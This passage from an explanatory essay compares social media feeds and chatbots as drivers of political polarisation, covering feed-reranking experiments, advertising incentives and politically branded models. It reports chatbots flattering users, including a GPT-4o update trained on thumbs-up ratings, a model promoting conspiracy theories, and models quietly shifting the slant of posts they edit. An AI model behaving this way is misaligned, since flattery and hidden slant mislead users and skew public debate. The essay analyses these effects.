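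After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts down some people's feeds for a week and added about 11 flagged posts a day to other people's. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party have cooled by about this much every three years or so. However, either effect could plausibly be close to zero, and nobody knows how long they last. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello says in Scientific American that they might fade or build up over time.

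People on Facebook had also seen less uncivil language, but they had not become less hostile to the other party. One reason for the different results may be that the X extension removed about 91 percent of the posts it targeted. Political posts also made up far more of the feed on X, at 32 percent of what participants saw, although the researchers had excluded people who saw very few of them.

### Comparing the mechanisms

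Chatbots and feeds can both give people more of what they already believe, but they do it in different ways:

| | Social media feed | Chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content comes from | Software picks from posts that people wrote | A model writes new text |
| How it adapts to the user | Mostly from clicks, likes and follows | From the user's own words and any stored memory |
| Whose approval the user gets | Other people's, often in public | One chatbot's, in private |
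| Number of voices | Many | One |
| How the user can hear the other side | By following or searching for other accounts | By asking |
| What outsiders can inspect | The posts in a volunteer's feed | The transcript, if the user shares it |

A feed can only show what somebody has posted. When Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded posts down, politically neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones did, because most people follow few accounts that lean the other way. A chatbot can write Ruth a good case for the bypass even if nobody in her town has posted one. It can also support an idea that nobody else holds, but no feed could have sent Allan Brooks hundreds of posts praising his formula, because hardly anyone had heard of it.

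Feeds and chatbots also respond to different signals. Piccardi and colleagues describe a suspected loop in which people click on posts that fit their politics, the software counts each click as approval, and the feed becomes more partisan. But people also click on posts that annoy them, so if Ruth opens one that calls shopkeepers greedy, she may get more like it. Asia Times quotes a 2024 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, compared with a feed in date order. A chatbot mostly works from what Ruth writes, so it is less likely to provoke her by accident and more likely to build on an opinion she has stated. If it saves that opinion in a memory profile, the opinion may keep affecting its answers, much as the accounts people followed on X kept affecting their feeds.

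Social media also rewards people for what they say. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* (2026), Brady and Finkel, two professors at Northwestern University, explain that users who get likes for posting moral outrage learn to post more of it. The loudest users then make other people seem more hostile than they are. Ruth has no audience when she talks to a chatbot, so she can concede a point about the bypass without the other shopkeepers seeing it. She also doesn't scroll past insults from commuters. A private chat therefore lacks much of what the X extension changed, which is a reason to expect chatbots to cause less hostility between groups than feeds do. But if Ruth makes a wild claim about the council in a private chat, only the chatbot can correct her, whereas a neighbour might do so if she posted it on social media.

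A chatbot's single voice can be more persuasive than a feed's many voices because the chatbot can answer each of Ruth's objections in turn. A single open debate in Velez and colleagues' basic income experiment moved opinions three times as far as seven weeks of X's algorithm did. The comparison is rough because X's algorithm was not built to argue for a position.

A chatbot's single voice should at least make it obvious that all its arguments come from one source, whereas ten posts in a feed that repeat one false report can look like ten independent reports. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, call this mistake correlation neglect: treating connected sources as independent and becoming overconfident as a result. Chatbot users can make the same mistake if they count five conversations with the same model as five opinions. The mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* depends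 on an error of this kind. Because millions of people use the same model, a slant in it reaches all of them, which is why homogenisation is a bigger concern with chatbots than with feeds.

It is much easier to ask for the other side's view with a chatbot than to find it on social media. Ruth can type "what would a commuter say?" and get a civil answer, while on social media she would have to find commuters to follow and put up with whatever else they post. Seeing more posts from the other side also doesn't reliably reduce polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues cite two field experiments in which people saw more posts from the other party. Polarisation fell in one and rose in the other.

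However, people only ask for the other side if they want it, and in the search experiments they more often asked about their own. Most X users in 2023 also kept the feed the company had chosen for them, although they could change it with a tap. So a chatbot's answers to people who don't ask for balance probably matter more than the answers it can give on request.

Outsiders can study a feed more easily than a chatbot. Gauthier and colleagues had hundreds of volunteers save the first 100 posts in both the chronological and algorithmic versions of their X feed, which showed what the algorithm had promoted and demoted. Chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed. Researchers can switch off a chatbot's memory or remove its system prompt, but its answers still reflect choices the company made in training. A transcript records everything the chatbot wrote to a user but not the hidden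 parts of the context, and few people would share conversations about their quarrels and worries with a researcher. Companies can also change either product during a study without telling anyone.

### Do companies sell accuracy or attention?

These differences show what chatbots make possible. Which possibilities become common depends partly on what companies earn money from.

In March 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams argued in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that chatbots will return influence to experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the main steps of his argument. Social media let people bypass editors and other gatekeepers, so views that experts reject, from conspiracy theories to quack medicine, found large audiences. AI companies, by contrast, hope to make huge profits by putting "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands".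 A chatbot that spread partisan or false claims would be a worse product and would expose the company to lawsuits and bad publicity. Williams therefore calls chatbots a "technocratising" force.

Williams also thinks chatbots can persuade people better than human experts can. According to the news site Hvylya, he points out that chatbots can answer each person's particular questions without getting tired, and that people don't feel talked down to. He expects only a modest effect, because most people pay little attention to politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

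Williams builds on the work of the journalist Dylan Matthews. *Pro-social media*, by Matthews, describes social media as a diverging technology that gives each person a version of reality their neighbours may not recognise, and argues that chatbots are a converging technology. Burn-Murdoch tested this idea in the Financial Times analysis and reports that chatbots had a moderating effect on average, even when they had information about the users' politics.

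The argument from incentives is strongest where users can tell that an answer is wrong. A programmer whose code crashes will complain or switch to a rival. If a chatbot gives Ruth a slanted account of the bypass, she has no such clear sign of error and may even think the answer is especially good. Cheng and Reshidi model a similar problem, in which users seldom check answers they expected. Competition over accuracy could therefore produce excellent tax advice without eliminating flattery about politics or relationships.

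Roper is sceptical for other reasons. Models also learn from the prejudices in their training data, and the companies that own them are gatekeepers too, with less interest than newspapers in challenging people in power.

Brady and Finkel reply that the incentive to hold users' attention will prevail. They argue that Facebook wanted to keep people on the site because it sold advertising, and its software promoted divisive posts because those held people's attention, though the company never set out to polarise anyone. Chatbots are already sycophantic, and their makers have started selling advertising too. Brady and Finkel expect this to push companies to design chatbots that keep people chatting, which seldom means challenging their opinions. Users would then have long conversations that validate their political grievances and leave them more contemptuous of the other side.

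They also object that the encouraging results come from chatbots that researchers designed to challenge people with evidence. That is true of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but not of the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found with their baseline chatbot.

The claim that flattery keeps people chatting has mixed support, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. A company that wants attention may also have less to gain from hostility than Brady and Finkel assume, which weakens part of the analogy with feeds. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts in general got more engagement than other posts, but the hostile posts they targeted got no more than moderate political posts. X's algorithm did favour popular posts, though. The posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes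 on average as those in the date-ordered feed.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) takes a third position. It predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will continue to see little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The small share of politics in Facebook feeds and in conversations with Claude fits this prediction. The prediction is less reassuring about personal advice, which people seek from chatbots even if they have no interest in the news.

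### Advertising, political branding and chatbots inside feeds

Chatbot companies are already starting to sell attention as well as accuracy. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February it was showing them to hundreds of millions of users of the free version. Brady and Finkel report that within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. Google had told advertisers that it planned to put ads in Gemini in 2026. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel think an advertising business can change what a company trains its model to do even if advertisers never alter a reply.

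Advertising makes long conversations more valuable to a chatbot company. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who pays a fixed fee and chats all night costs the company money. With ads, the same conversation gives the company more chances to earn money. Enríquez and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality has dropped roughly tenfold each year, which makes long conversations cheaper to provide with or without ads. But no experiment has yet compared the same chatbot's answers before and after its maker began to depend on advertising, so the effect on sycophancy is still a prediction.

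OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, nine months before it announced its advertising test, so subscriptions alone evidently don't prevent flattery. On the other hand, OpenAI withdrew the update within days of the complaints, as Williams's argument about reputation would predict. But those complaints were about a change that many people could see at once, and a slow drift towards agreement might not provoke any.

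Enríquez and colleagues argue that developers should judge AI systems for public debate by how well they support informed and representative discussion, not by engagement. They point out that even user satisfaction can be a misleading measure, because users may prefer validation to being challenged. A company could, for instance, measure whether people can state the other side's best argument after a conversation. That would cost more than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a product that scored well might be less popular.

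Williams's argument fits politically branded chatbots less well. If every company competes to be accurate, their chatbots should give similar answers, yet Musk's Grok has a different political reputation from its rivals. Burn-Murdoch, who placed Grok on the centre-right, found that chatbots as a whole still moderated people's views after he accounted for partisans choosing different chatbots. Writing in UnHerd, Rosen-Birch questions whether "centre-right" fits a model that once called itself "MechaHitler" and, he says, routinely promotes conspiracy theories about race and intelligence. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model can be centre-right on average across ordinary policy questions and still give extreme answers on a few subjects.

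If more companies sold chatbots to one political side, selective exposure would begin with the choice of chatbot. Ruth could pick one known for opposing new roads, much as people pick a newspaper, and get one-sided answers even if it never flattered her. It would also sometimes disagree with her, since its positions wouldn't depend on each user's opinion. Such a chatbot would be closer to traditional partisan media than to a personal echo chamber.

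Chatbots and feeds are also merging. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertising on its social platforms, so something Ruth types in a private chat can affect the ads in her feed. Social platforms also offer AI tools that write, edit or explain posts. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models consistently changed the slant of posts on disputed topics, even when told to preserve the meaning. If thousands of people use the same model to edit their posts, a feed could contain many posts that lean slightly the same way, and readers would have no sign that the same model had edited them.

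Language models can also make feeds less hostile. Piccardi and colleagues used one to find the posts that their extension moved down, which would have been impractical for people to do in real time. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt less anger and sadness while scrolling, and they did not use X measurably less. A platform could therefore do the same without much risk to its advertising income, although a larger study might find a small loss.
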